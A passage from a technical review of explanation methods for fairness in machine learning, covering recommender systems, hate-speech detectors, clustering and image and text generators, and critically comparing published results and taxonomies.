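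Even in the best results, less popular items fill only 10% of the places, whereas parity would require 80%, their share of the catalogue. A second fairness measure in the paper obscures this gap because its figures match a target of 20%, the popular items' share of the catalogue.

CEF's top five features for Yelp were meal, cheese, dish, chicken and taste. A designer could use this list to decide which features to erase, but it doesn't show why they favour popular restaurants.

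### Choosing whole attributes

*Counterfactual Explanation for Fairness in Recommendation* argues that methods like CEF can change attributes to meaningless values, such as a gender of 0.19. Its method, CFairER, instead selects whole attributes, such as a user's gender or a film's genre. It first uses a learned filter to discard attributes that seem irrelevant. It then searches the rest, with a reward whenever adding an attribute to the recommender's vectors reduces the difference in exposure by a set amount, and a further reward for keeping the vectors close to their original values.

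The researchers compared CFairER with CEF and other methods by erasing the attributes each method selected. The table shows popular items' share of the top 40 places, then usefulness (NDCG, from 0 to 1), both measured after 20 attributes were erased.

| Attributes erased | Yelp | Films | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.7%, 0.012 | 16.9%, 0.035 | 76.9%, 0.059 |
| Chosen by CEF | 14.2%, 0.023 | 9.5%, 0.081 | 56.0%, 0.100 |
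| Chosen by CFairER | 13.0%, 0.029 | 11.0%, 0.090 | 57.4%, 0.119 |

CFairER's recommendations were the most useful on all three datasets. The paper concludes that they were also the fairest, but CEF gave popular items a smaller share of the recommendations on two of the three. A smaller share isn't always fairer, because popular items again make up 20% of the catalogue and should get 20% of the recommendations by the parity standard in CFairER's search. Every method gave them less than that on the Yelp and film data, and random erasure came closest to 20% on Yelp. A smaller share clearly means less unfairness only on the music data.

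CFairER looks for attributes that make exposure fairer when added, but in the test the researchers removed those attributes and again expected exposure to become fairer. It isn't obvious why adding and removing the same attribute should both help. The best evidence for choosing features by explanation therefore comes from CEF's test on Yelp and from the music data, where CEF and CFairER both did much better than random erasure on fairness and usefulness.

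### Explanations of hate-speech detectors

*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested the same explanation methods for three purposes: identifying biased predictions, choosing the fairest of several models, and reducing bias during training. The models decide whether an online comment is toxic. The researchers fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for this task and prompted three newer ones (Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to answer yes or no.

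The comments came from two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, and mentioned a race (Black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). The researchers left out comments that insulted a group with a slur, because a slur is a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic.

They measured the unfairness of a single prediction by swapping the words that identify the group. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its own answer, the individual unfairness is

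$$\left| f(x) - \text{average of } f(x') \text{ over the other groups} \right|$$

where $x'$ is the same comment about another group. Suppose a model is 70% sure that a comment about Muslims is toxic, but only 60% and 50% sure of the same comment about Christians and Jews. The average for the other groups is 55%, so the individual unfairness is 15 percentage points.

All 16 explanation methods give each word a score for its contribution to the prediction:

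- Three use attention, the weights with which a language model combines information from different words.
- Eight come from four techniques that trace a prediction back through the network: gradients, input × gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so each technique produces a list of effects. The "mean" version averages the effects and the "L2" version takes their overall size.
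- Two use occlusion, which hides a word and measures how much the prediction changes. One version keeps the direction of the change and the other ignores it.
- KernelSHAP approximates Shapley values.
- DecompX works only with BERT and RoBERTa, and Progressive Inference only with the three prompted models.

A comment's reliance score is the score of the group word with the largest effect in either direction. If one group word scores 0.2 and another scores −0.5, the reliance score is −0.5.

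### Identifying biased predictions

If explanations can reveal bias, predictions that rely more on group words should have higher individual unfairness. Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness separately for each combination of group and answer, then averaged the absolute values. These are some of the correlations for race in Civil Comments.

| Explanation method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
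|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion and the L2 methods generally did well across models and types of bias. The mean versions did much worse, probably because opposite effects cancel. Effects of 3 and −3 average to zero, although their L2 norm is about 4.2.

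Standard faithfulness tests check whether an explanation picks out the words that matter to the prediction. Results on these tests didn't show which methods would do well. DecompX was the most faithful method for BERT, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. The tests cover every word in a comment, while the reliance score covers only the group words.

Occlusion has an advantage in this test because it resembles the unfairness measure. Occlusion hides a group word, the measure swaps it for another, and both record how much the prediction changes. An auditor with a list of group words could swap them and skip the explanation. This would take one extra run of the model for each alternative group, whereas explaining one comment by occlusion took over four seconds with Qwen3-4B.

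An explanation can still help someone see why a prediction looks suspicious. In a small study with six annotators and 48 comments, the annotators' ratings of bias had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness when they saw occlusion scores without a direction, and 0.40 when they saw attention scores. The annotators found the L2 version of input × gradient the easiest to interpret, but the correlation with it was only 0.12.

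### Asking language models to judge bias

Wang and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify the biased predictions. They had Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B assess 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments about race. In one test, they asked the model whether stereotypes had influenced the prediction. In the other, they asked it to list the five words that had influenced the prediction most, and they flagged the prediction if the list included a group word. They compared both tests with a rule that flags the half of the predictions with the strongest gradient (L2) reliance.

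| Method | Predictions flagged | Unfairness of the flagged | Unfairness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, asked about bias | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, asked about bias | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient reliance, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When Qwen3-4B judged predictions directly, the ones it flagged as unfair were fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but flagged few predictions. Both judges are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so stronger judges might do better.

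Within each combination of group and answer, the correlation between gradient reliance's flags and unfairness was only 0.19, even though the method looks almost perfect in the last row of the table. The best correlation for a judge was 0.10. Some of the contrast in the table may reflect the model's confidence. When a model is nearly certain of its answer, gradients tend to be small for every word, and swapping a word changes little. Normalising the scores would probably have removed much of this effect, but Wang and colleagues used raw scores because they worked better.

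### Choosing the fairest model

Reliance scores were much less useful for comparing models. The researchers compared seven versions of each fine-tuned model (one ordinary and six trained to reduce bias) and four versions of each prompted model, each with a different prompt. They ranked the versions by average reliance on group words in a few hundred validation comments, then checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test comments.

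No explanation method consistently did as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation comments. For the prompted models, the direct measurement ranked every candidate correctly. It also often required less computation, so there is little reason to select models by their explanations.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how explanation methods distribute their scores. A reliance of 0.3 may therefore mean different things in two models, even if, within one model, a higher score usually indicates a more biased prediction. The invented lender could create a similar problem by recording income in hundreds instead of thousands. Each extra unit would then have a tenth of the effect on the margin, but every decision would stay the same.

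Differences in error rates between groups were even harder to predict. Neither the explanations nor direct measurements on the validation comments ranked the models by these differences better than chance.

### Penalising reliance during training

For the third purpose, the researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa to rely less on group words. The training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{debias}}$$

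where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors in detecting toxicity, $L_{\text{debias}}$ is the average reliance on the group words in a comment, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried five strengths for each method and chose the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on validation comments. DeepLift, DecompX and KernelSHAP don't fit easily into training, so the researchers left them out.

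They measured individual unfairness and the gaps between groups in accuracy, false alarms (harmless comments that the model labels toxic) and misses (toxic comments that it labels harmless). If staying online is the favourable decision, the gap in false alarms is the equal-opportunity gap between comments about different groups.

The gap in misses narrowed considerably for race, gender and religion. Individual unfairness also fell for race, the accuracy gap narrowed for gender, and all three gaps narrowed for religion. Accuracy usually changed little. Attention and the L2 version of input × gradient gave the most reliable results.

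However, some fairness measures got worse. These are the results, in percentage points, for BERT and race in Civil Comments when the penalty used the averaged version of integrated gradients.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Gap in false alarms | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Gap in misses | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| Individual unfairness | 3.6 | 3.0 |

The penalty narrowed the gap between races in how often the model missed harmful comments, but more than tripled the gap in how often it flagged harmless ones. (The paper gives 3.34 for both of the first two gaps with the penalty, which may be a copying error.) The researchers selected models separately for each measure, so the penalised figures don't describe a single model, and a company that deploys only one might not match them all.

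### When a feature only looks unimportant

Five years earlier, Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me*, found that reducing the importance of a sensitive feature didn't reliably make models fairer. They applied a similar penalty to neural networks trained on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and criminal justice. Six explanation methods then gave the sensitive feature much less importance, with little loss of accuracy. But on six fairness measures, some models became fairer, some less fair, and others hardly changed.

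Dimanov and colleagues wanted to show that a model's explanations can mislead an auditor. Their models probably still used the sensitive feature, since they were more accurate than models with that feature held constant. They may also have relied on substitutes for the feature, as Begley and colleagues' retrained network relied on marital status.

Wang and colleagues attribute their better results to choosing the strength of the penalty to balance fairness and accuracy, whereas they say Dimanov and colleagues chose it for accuracy. This could explain the improvement in individual unfairness, which validation comments predicted well. It explains the gaps between groups less well, because the same researchers found that validation results ranked models no better than chance on those gaps. That test used different candidate models, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but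 it is unclear how much the choice of strength helped.

The two studies also dealt with different kinds of bias. Suppose another lender requires a margin of 20 from the comparison group and 24 from the protected group. Penalising its reliance on group membership would bring the two requirements closer. The lender in the earlier example requires 20 from everyone, so the same penalty would have no effect and the parity gap would stay at 0.2. A hate-speech detector that reacts to the word "Muslim" resembles the lender with two requirements. In models of income or credit, the bias can instead come through proxies for group membership, such as marital status.

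Training against an explanation method can also make that method less useful to an auditor. Occlusion and most L2 methods still gave higher scores to more biased predictions after training with the penalties, but attention scores became much less informative, especially in models trained with an attention penalty. Wang and colleagues point out that Dimanov and colleagues examined only the size of the importance scores, not whether they were higher for unfair predictions. An auditor should therefore avoid the explanation method that the developer used in training.

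### Comparison with ordinary mitigation

Developers can reduce bias without any explanations. One common method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds copies of training comments with the group words swapped, so that each comment appears with the same label for every group. Another balances the number of training examples from each group, and a stricter version also balances the toxic and harmless examples within each group.

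Wang and colleagues ran a preliminary test that combined these methods with penalties based on input × gradient. The table shows average individual unfairness in percentage points. The single-method figures are calculated from the differences they published.

| Training method | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups | 4.50 | 0.60 |
| Balanced groups and labels | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| Data augmentation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
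| Penalty, averaged version | 1.47 | 0.55 |
| Penalty, L2 version | 2.76 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation and averaged penalty | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Augmentation and L2 penalty | 0.21 | 0.37 |

On this measure, data augmentation alone did better than either penalty alone. This is unsurprising, because augmentation trains the model on the same kind of swap that the measure uses. Combining the methods did better still, but the comparison doesn't include accuracy. A model that gave every comment the same probability of being toxic would have an individual unfairness of zero, but it couldn't distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

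Data augmentation also has drawbacks. In the main experiments with BERT, it cut individual unfairness for race from 3.2 to 0.5 points, but widened the gap in misses from 10.0 to 18.5 points and reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 76.8%. None of the ordinary methods improved every measure. Because augmentation can widen the gap in misses, the penalties would be a useful addition if they reliably narrowed it.

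Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalties almost always match or beat ordinary methods on a combined score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and 100 minus the unfairness. At an accuracy of 80% and an unfairness of 3 points, removing all the unfairness would raise this score about as much as adding 2 points of accuracy. The comparison may also favour the penalties, because the researchers tuned the penalties' strength for each fairness measure but don't report a similar search for the ordinary methods. A fairer test would give every method the same number of attempts and require one final model to do well on all the measures.

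They acknowledge other limits. Most of the evidence concerns hate speech, although a test on the sentiment of tweets gave similar results for identifying bias. Model selection might work better with other ways of summarising explanations, and training with other ways of setting the penalty. No explanation method was best for every purpose. They studied individual unfairness in more depth than gaps between groups, and excluded models that write out their reasoning before answering.

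### Fairer decisions or more similar explanations

Several methods from 2026 penalise differences between groups' explanations instead of reliance on a sensitive feature. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* compares people with the same true label. It calculates how much each feature contributes to a prediction relative to a typical member of each group, and penalises the model when these contributions change with the choice of group. On four datasets, this greatly reduced the differences in explanations while keeping accuracy and the fairness of decisions competitive. The experiments covered only tabular data and binary protected attributes. The main gain was in the explanations, so these results give a developer who wants to close a parity gap little reason to add the penalty.

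*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) also treats fair predictions and fair explanations as separate aims. Its method trains a hate speech detector to rely on the words that human annotators marked as important, while discouraging it from encoding group membership. The researchers varied the strength of that discouragement and measured the effect on predictive performance and on group differences in how well explanations matched the annotators' choices.

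Some methods penalise differences in explanations as well as in decisions because equal decisions can hide unequal treatment, as with Popoola and Sheppard's two loan applicants. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) does this in medical image classification, with separate penalties for differences in outputs and in features' contributions. It compares models trained with neither penalty, each one alone, and both. Comparing the two single-penalty models can show whether penalising explanations makes decisions fairer than penalising decisions directly, which a comparison with only an unpenalised model can't show.

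## Gaps in the classification

The 2024 table has no entries for hate-speech detectors or medical image classifiers. Fragkathoulas and colleagues covered only tabular data, graphs, recommendation and ranking, and they ended their paper with a list of things that researchers had hardly tried. Some gaps also appear in the table as combinations of codes that no entry has. Others are harder to notice because the table has no column for the relevant properties.

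### Empty combinations

Post-hoc methods can have 18 combinations of codes, since there are three codes for access, two for agnosticism and three for coverage. The published codes use only 4 of these combinations. The corrected codes use 6, if the knowledge-graph re-ranking counts as model-specific. Each table cell gives the number of entries with local coverage, global coverage and both.

| Access and models | Published codes | Corrected codes |
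|---|---|---|
| Black-box, any model | 3, 10, 6 | 0, 5, 8 |
| Black-box, certain models | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Gradient, any model | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Gradient, certain models | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 5, 0 |
| Full, any model | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Full, certain models | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

The six combinations that pair gradient or full access with "any model" should stay empty, because a gradient method doesn't work on a decision tree, and a method that uses a model's internals depends on how that model is built. The other 12 combinations make sense, but 6 of them still have no entry after the corrections.

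Work outside the table covers at least four of the six. Counterfactual situation testing gives a single complainant a local explanation from recorded decisions, without looking inside a model. In their hate-speech study, Wang and colleagues used gradients to score single comments, then averaged the scores to compare whole models. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses full access to image generators, both for single pairs of prompts and for the generator as a whole.

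A model-specific method can also be black-box. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) audits text-to-image models by prompting them for pictures of objects, with and without a mention of someone's age, gender or ethnicity. A second model then lists visual attributes such as colour, shape and style, and the audit measures how much they differ between the prompts. The audit doesn't use the generator's internals, but it works only with models that turn a prompt into a picture.

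That leaves two combinations, both local: explanations from queries to one type of model, and explanations from a model's internals. Neither looks impossible. A developer who has to answer a complaint about one decision could use the model's internals, which outsiders rarely see.

### Regression and more than two groups

Binary classification makes unfairness fairly easy to define, because one of the two decisions is favourable. Regression predicts a number instead. Suppose the invented lender gives everyone a loan and uses a linear model to set its size. The difference between the groups' average loans then splits exactly among the features:

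$$\bar{f}_{\text{comparison}} - \bar{f}_{\text{protected}} = \sum_i \beta_i \left(\bar{x}_{i,\text{comparison}} - \bar{x}_{i,\text{protected}}\right)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the model's weight for feature $i$ and the bars denote group averages. If the model uses income, debt and years in the current job, but the groups' averages differ only in income, the whole difference comes from income, however heavily the model weighs the other two.

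*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) has a similar example with three features, only one of which depends on the group. All three can have non-zero weights, so the weights don't reveal the source of the unequal treatment. Its solution works like Ferrara's inspector, with a linear model as the second classifier. Only the group-dependent feature helps the linear model predict people's group, so it can be identified as the source. The test doesn't require a record of true outcomes.

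Researchers still tend to measure gaps between groups in regression without explaining them. *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares a linear model's mean absolute error across genders, age groups and ethnic groups. Mean absolute error ignores the direction of the errors, so a model that made every protected applicant's loan 3 units too small and every comparison applicant's 3 units too large would show no gap.

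The regression gap is probably easier to close than it appears from the table. Begley and colleagues' Shapley method already divides differences in numerical scores, so it should work for loan sizes with little change.

There is more new work on comparing several groups, which is a different problem from predicting several classes. Five groups make ten pairs, and a single unfairness score doesn't show which pair is responsible. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) estimates the disparity between every pair for different values of a feature and ranks features by the largest disparity. On a dataset of students, past failures and time spent going out were associated with larger gender disparities, and the estimates were larger for girls and women. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) attributes differences in predictive reliability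 to features and tests whether the remaining differences are statistically significant. It explicitly avoids a causal interpretation, so a developer can use it to decide which features to investigate, but not what to change.

### Clustering

A clustering algorithm sorts people by similarity, with no correct answers to learn from, no record of merit and often no favourable outcome. In *State-of-the-art on Fair Clustering*, Karra and Pitoura describe several competing standards of fairness. Balance requires each cluster to mix the groups. If a cluster has $r$ members of one group and $b$ of the other, its balance is the smaller of $r/b$ and $b/r$, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if one group is absent. Social fairness compares how far each group's members are from the centres of their clusters, since a distant centre represents them poorly.

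Two of the table's creators have since helped to carry distances like those in burden over to clustering. Karra, Papanikou and colleagues (2026), in *UniFair*, work mainly with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each person to the nearest of $k$ centres. The smallest change that would move someone into another cluster is their distance from the boundary halfway between the two nearest centres:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{d_2^2 - d_1^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_2 - \mu_1 \rVert}$$

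where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the person's distances from the centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. With centres at 0 and 10, a person at 3 has distances of 3 and 7, which gives (49 − 9)/20 = 2. The boundary is at 5, so that is correct. Karra and colleagues square this distance and average it over each group.

The result looks much like burden, but it is meant to be large. Closeness to a boundary is treated as instability, because a small error in someone's record could put them in a different cluster. That is reasonable if all the clusters are equally good. But if a bank reserves its best offers for one cluster, a person outside it would rather be near its boundary, and moving the boundary away from their group would make things worse for them.

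In each round, the UniFair algorithm assigns people to centres, finds the group closest to the boundaries and the group with the highest clustering cost, and shifts the centres to help both. On tabular and image data, this reduced both kinds of disparity with a modest increase in overall clustering cost. UniFair mitigates these disparities but doesn't identify the features that keep a group near a boundary.

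Research on counterfactual explanations for clusters remains limited, according to *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (Fawley and Cordeiro de Amorim, 2026). The paper mentions an unpublished study by Karra and others that uses counterfactuals to find features acting as proxies for sensitive attributes. It also corrects a flaw in the method of *Counterfactual Explanations for k-means and Gaussian Clustering* (2025), which moves a person across the boundary between their current centre and the target centre, even though a third centre may then be closest. For example, if the centres are at 0, 4 and 10, a person at 1 who wants to join the cluster at 10 crosses the boundary between 0 and 10 at 5, but is not closest to 10 until they pass 7. The 2026 method therefore requires the new point to be closer to the target centre than to any other.

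The method doesn't compare groups, and it has trouble with data that mix numbers and categories. On the German credit data, which is widely used in fairness research, the clustering put all its weight on a single category of credit history. Research on clustering has advanced more than research on regression since 2024, but mostly in making clusters fairer and explaining individual assignments. Work on explaining why clusters treat groups differently is still at an early stage.

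### Models that generate images and text

Fragkathoulas and colleagues omit generative models even from their list of gaps, though much work on these models has appeared since. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes six kinds of bias: under-representation, stereotyping, amplification of patterns in the training data, unwanted roles in scenes with several people, selective censorship, and lower accuracy for some groups. One model produced about 10% women when prompted for an engineer, although women made up 25% of the training set. That is about 15 percentage points below the training data and 40 below an even split. The survey doesn't choose an ideal proportion, and an explanation of the first gap doesn't necessarily explain the second.

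Part of the bias comes from the data, but a shortage of minority images does not explain it well on its own. *BiasIG* (2026) argues that a model that had seen too few images of a minority would under-represent that minority in every context. The eight models it tested leaned towards discrimination instead, and the results depended on what the prompt described.

Prompt processing can also add bias. Many newer image generators use a language model to interpret or expand what the user typed. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) tested prompts at four levels of complexity, starting with just an occupation. As the prompts became more elaborate, the images matched them better but also became more biased. Hidden instructions to the language model also affected the bias, and developers can rewrite those instructions without retraining.

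Chen and colleagues look for bias inside the image network. They run the generator on two prompts from the same random starting point, replace one layer's output in the first run with its output from the second, and measure how much more the first image resembles the second. A few layers have most of the influence. Early ones set the structure of the picture, middle ones draw stereotypical concepts from the text, and late ones spread those concepts across the image. Because the score compares whole images, a layer could also score highly for reasons unrelated to gender or race. The better evidence is that pushing only these layers in a learned direction made the people in the images more diverse, with little loss of quality, in both generators tested.

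Researchers have searched language models in a similar way. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) used gradients to trace each biased association in BERT models to an average of 1.2 to 2.5 neurons, while a simpler method flagged 5 to 88. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found most of a model's bias neurons in its top two layers. Their distribution was closest to the overall pattern for English and furthest from it for Filipino, so an explanation worked out in English may not hold in other languages.

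*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) studied models that predict a patient's race from clinical notes containing only indirect clues, such as language or country. One model labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Altering neurons that respond to direct mentions of race removed this error, but altering those that respond to indirect clues left some of the bias in place.

These explanations may not hold after a model is fine-tuned. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, traced bias in GPT-2 and Llama 2 to connections in a few layers, but the connections changed when they fine-tuned the models, even on material unrelated to bias. Removing the connections also harmed other abilities, such as recognising names. The study examined stereotypes in generated text, so a lender that used a language model would still have to show that the same connections affect its loan approvals.

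### Criteria, levels and several explanations at once

Fragkathoulas and colleagues noted that most methods work with one type of fairness. The table has no entry for calibration, for example, although their taxonomy includes it. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) covers three families of fairness criteria with one method. Two of the families contain the parity and equal-opportunity gaps. The third, sufficiency, requires a decision to mean the same thing in both groups. The invented lender approves 4 people in the protected group, of whom 3 are creditworthy, and 6 in the comparison group, of whom 4 are creditworthy, so approval is a slightly stronger sign of creditworthiness in the protected group.

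The method first calculates each group's contribution to an outcome such as the approval rate, then divides each contribution among the features. Suppose income raises men's approval rate by 10 points and women's by 4, while marital status raises men's by 3 and lowers women's by 3. Each feature adds 6 points to the gap. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap by lowering both groups' rates, while reducing the role of marital status would lower men's rate and raise women's. A single figure for each feature's share of the gap does not show this difference, which matters when choosing a remedy.

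Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also address the call for several explanations at once. They apply five attribution rules, including the Shapley value, and classify a feature as unfair if most of the rules agree. By most of the rules, age and working hours disadvantaged women in the Adult data, while marital status disadvantaged men. Pan and colleagues instead attributed the largest share of the gap in men's favour to marital status. The two analyses use different models and treat missing features differently, which may explain the conflict. A vote among the five rules can't reveal this conflict, because they all start from the same values.

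A vote also reduces several explanations to one result, whereas Fragkathoulas and colleagues wanted to give users more options. *Fair Recourse for All* comes closer to doing so because it provides a short list of actions.

Progress on linking individual and group fairness is mixed. *Fair Recourse for All* claims to cover both, but even its individual criterion compares groups. *FACEGroup* finds subgroups whose members have similar counterfactuals and measures fairness for these subgroups as well as for whole groups, which is more fine-grained but still doesn't measure fairness for individuals. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) matches individual credit applicants of similar merit across groups and checks whether the model's explanations for them are consistent. Each match is evidence about individual fairness, and many matches together also provide some evidence about group fairness.

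Joint measures of usefulness, fairness and explainability mostly cover only two of the three. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* measures how much of the difference in feature contributions cancels out when they are added together, as when income and debt offset each other. But in the image classifiers it was designed for, the features are unnamed numbers inside a network, so a high value is more a warning than an explanation. Popoola and Sheppard doubt that a model can fully achieve all three properties, and regard the tension between fairness, accuracy and explainability as structural.

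Researchers have responded least to the call for fairness criteria that adapt to changing data and social norms. Monitoring methods such as the one in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* can detect when a model starts to treat groups unequally, but they apply a fixed standard to changing data. It isn't obvious that the standard should adapt. If the invented lender's gap grew from 0.2 to 0.3 and the permitted gap grew with it, the audit would report no problem.

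### Properties without a column

**Data and protected attributes.** Whether an auditor can use a method often depends on its data requirements, but the 2024 table doesn't record those requirements. *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?* (Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson, 2021) presents a checklist that does cover data and applies it to four explanation tools using COMPAS. Two tools could reveal imbalances in the data, but none let users mark an attribute as sensitive and see how it affected the model's performance. The checklist records only whether a tool has a feature, not how well the feature works.

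Researchers disagree about whether causal assumptions are avoidable. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* uses matching because accurate causal graphs are difficult to build, but matching still requires someone to decide what counts as merit. If the protected group earns less because of discrimination and the matching treats income as merit, it will pair a protected applicant with a less capable applicant from the other group, and the comparison will show no unfairness. Deck and colleagues cite a deeper objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who question whether it is valid to imagine the same person with a different sex.

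Reliability is harder to reduce to a code because it can differ between groups, so an entry such as "reliable" would need to specify the groups it applies to. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) tested explanation methods on language models and found many significant gender differences in how faithfully the explanations reflected the model. A larger model generally had fewer disparities, but even with that model, the popular methods LIME and SHAP almost always gave explanations that differed in complexity between genders on one dataset.

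Deliberate manipulation is another problem. According to Deck and colleagues, Slack and others (2021) showed that counterfactual explanations can conceal differences in how hard it is to obtain recourse, and Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) proved that a person who receives a single explanation remotely can't detect a lie. An applicant told that the shortfall was 2 can't know whether the lender used that rule. Comparing many applicants' letters might reveal inconsistencies, which is a reason to record whether a method needs one person's data or many people's.

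Computing time can rule out an otherwise suitable method. An exact Shapley calculation with 20 features considers more than a million combinations. The equal surplus value, one of Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' five rules, credits each feature with what it achieves alone and splits the remainder equally, so it needs only 22 values: one for each feature, one for all of them together and one for none. With two features, it gives the same answer as the Shapley value. With more, it ignores most interactions between features, and a table that recorded only speed would make it look like the better choice.

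Finally, the classification has no column for audience. GNNUERS is for system designers, a recourse letter is for an applicant, and a summary of subgroups is for an auditor, but readers can infer this only from the output column.

### Rival classifications

Deck and colleagues classified claims instead of methods. They started with 1,003 records found by September 2022 and reduced the claims in 175 papers to seven. In the table below, "formal fairness" means a mathematical standard such as parity.

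| Claim about explanations | Nearest goal in the 2024 table |
|---|---|
| They help achieve fairness in general | None |
| They let people report on formal fairness | Enhancing fairness metrics, in part |
| They let people analyse sources of formal unfairness | Understanding causes |
| They let people reduce formal unfairness | Mitigation |
| They inform people's judgements of fairness | None |
| They make people see a system as fairer | None |
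| They let people apply their own ideas of fairness | None |

The last three claims concern people, and the 2024 table has no category for them. The odd fairness type it lists for AReS, "user study", belongs with the fifth claim. Deck and colleagues ask anyone who makes such a claim to state which method and which standard of fairness they mean, how the method serves that standard, and who benefits. Readers can usually find the method and the standard in the table, but not the other two answers.

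Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, reviewed eleven papers and found four ways to classify methods: by how they work, by what they produce, by abstract properties such as coverage, or by a mixture of these. The 2024 table uses a mixture. Taxonomies often disagree about the same method, so disputed codes like those for CERTIFAI and Gopher are not unusual. For instance, one taxonomy says that DeepLIFT perturbs inputs and integrated gradients doesn't, while another says the reverse.

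Speith also shows that adding columns isn't a complete solution, since one earlier list of more than 30 properties is thorough but no longer gives an overview. Speith suggests a database of methods and a decision tree to help people choose. Data requirements and audience would work well as filters in such a database, where readers don't have to look at every property at once.

The seven dimensions of Popoola and Sheppard are closer to topics than to independent attributes. REFEREE, BIND and GNNUERS share a row because they all involve graphs, while CERTIFAI and FACTS for subgroups appear together under recourse. This makes it easier to find methods for a given problem, but the rows overlap, so a study of recourse for older women in a social network would fit three of them. The table also describes its entries as methods for the fairness of explanations, although REFEREE explains unfair predictions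 and doesn't test whether explanations are fair. Popoola and Sheppard do consider whether all groups are equally able to understand an explanation and act on it, which the other classifications miss, but they found no existing measure of this.

### Whether people recognise unfairness

Experiments suggest that explanations, which are meant to help people notice unfair treatment, can instead make it harder to notice. In an experiment by Angerschmid and others (2022), which Deck and colleagues summarise, explanations could raise participants' trust and sense of fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. Shulner-Tal and others (2022) found that people judged fairness mainly by whether the outcome was favourable, and generally considered a negative outcome unfair whatever the explanation. If the invented lender's applicants did the same, they would call the lender fair if approved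 and unfair if refused, and no one could learn anything from their answers about the gap between the groups.

Organisations also choose which explanations people see. John-Mathews (2022) calls an explanation's ability to expose an unfair incident its denunciatory power. An experiment in the paper indicated that providers have an incentive to pick the explanation with the least denunciatory power, because it draws the fewest complaints. A lender with a stricter threshold for the protected group could tell an applicant how much debt to repay without mentioning that someone in the other group with the same finances would already have been approved.

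The user studies of AReS and GLOBE-CE had more encouraging results, but the AReS study included only biased models. Deck and colleagues argue that people should see a system as fair if and only if it is, and testing this requires both fair and unfair models. If 90% of participants call the unfair model unfair but 85% say the same of the fair one, the explanation has barely helped them tell the two apart. Results of 60% and 10% would be far better, despite the lower detection rate.

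In Wang and colleagues' small study of hate-speech detectors, annotators were least accurate at judging bias when they used the explanation format they found easiest to interpret. A column for audience should therefore record what people can work out from an explanation, as well as whether they like it.

### Two methods with identical codes

CEF and GNNUERS have the same published codes in all ten columns except the free-text output. The corrected codes would separate them only by fairness type. The two methods also differ in ways that the taxonomy has no columns for.

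| | CEF | GNNUERS |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | Popular and less popular items | Users of different ages or genders |
| Data | Features of users and items, taken from reviews | Users' past choices, plus later ones to judge usefulness |
| Personal attributes | None needed | Age or gender of each user |
| Causal assumptions | None about people; changes only the recommender's inputs | None about people; deletes only links |
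| Reliability | Clear effect in tests on restaurants, hardly any on music | Sometimes narrowed the gap by harming both groups |
| Computing cost | A separate search for each feature | A full run of the recommender at every step |
| Audience | Designers deciding which features to use | Designers and companies examining users' histories |

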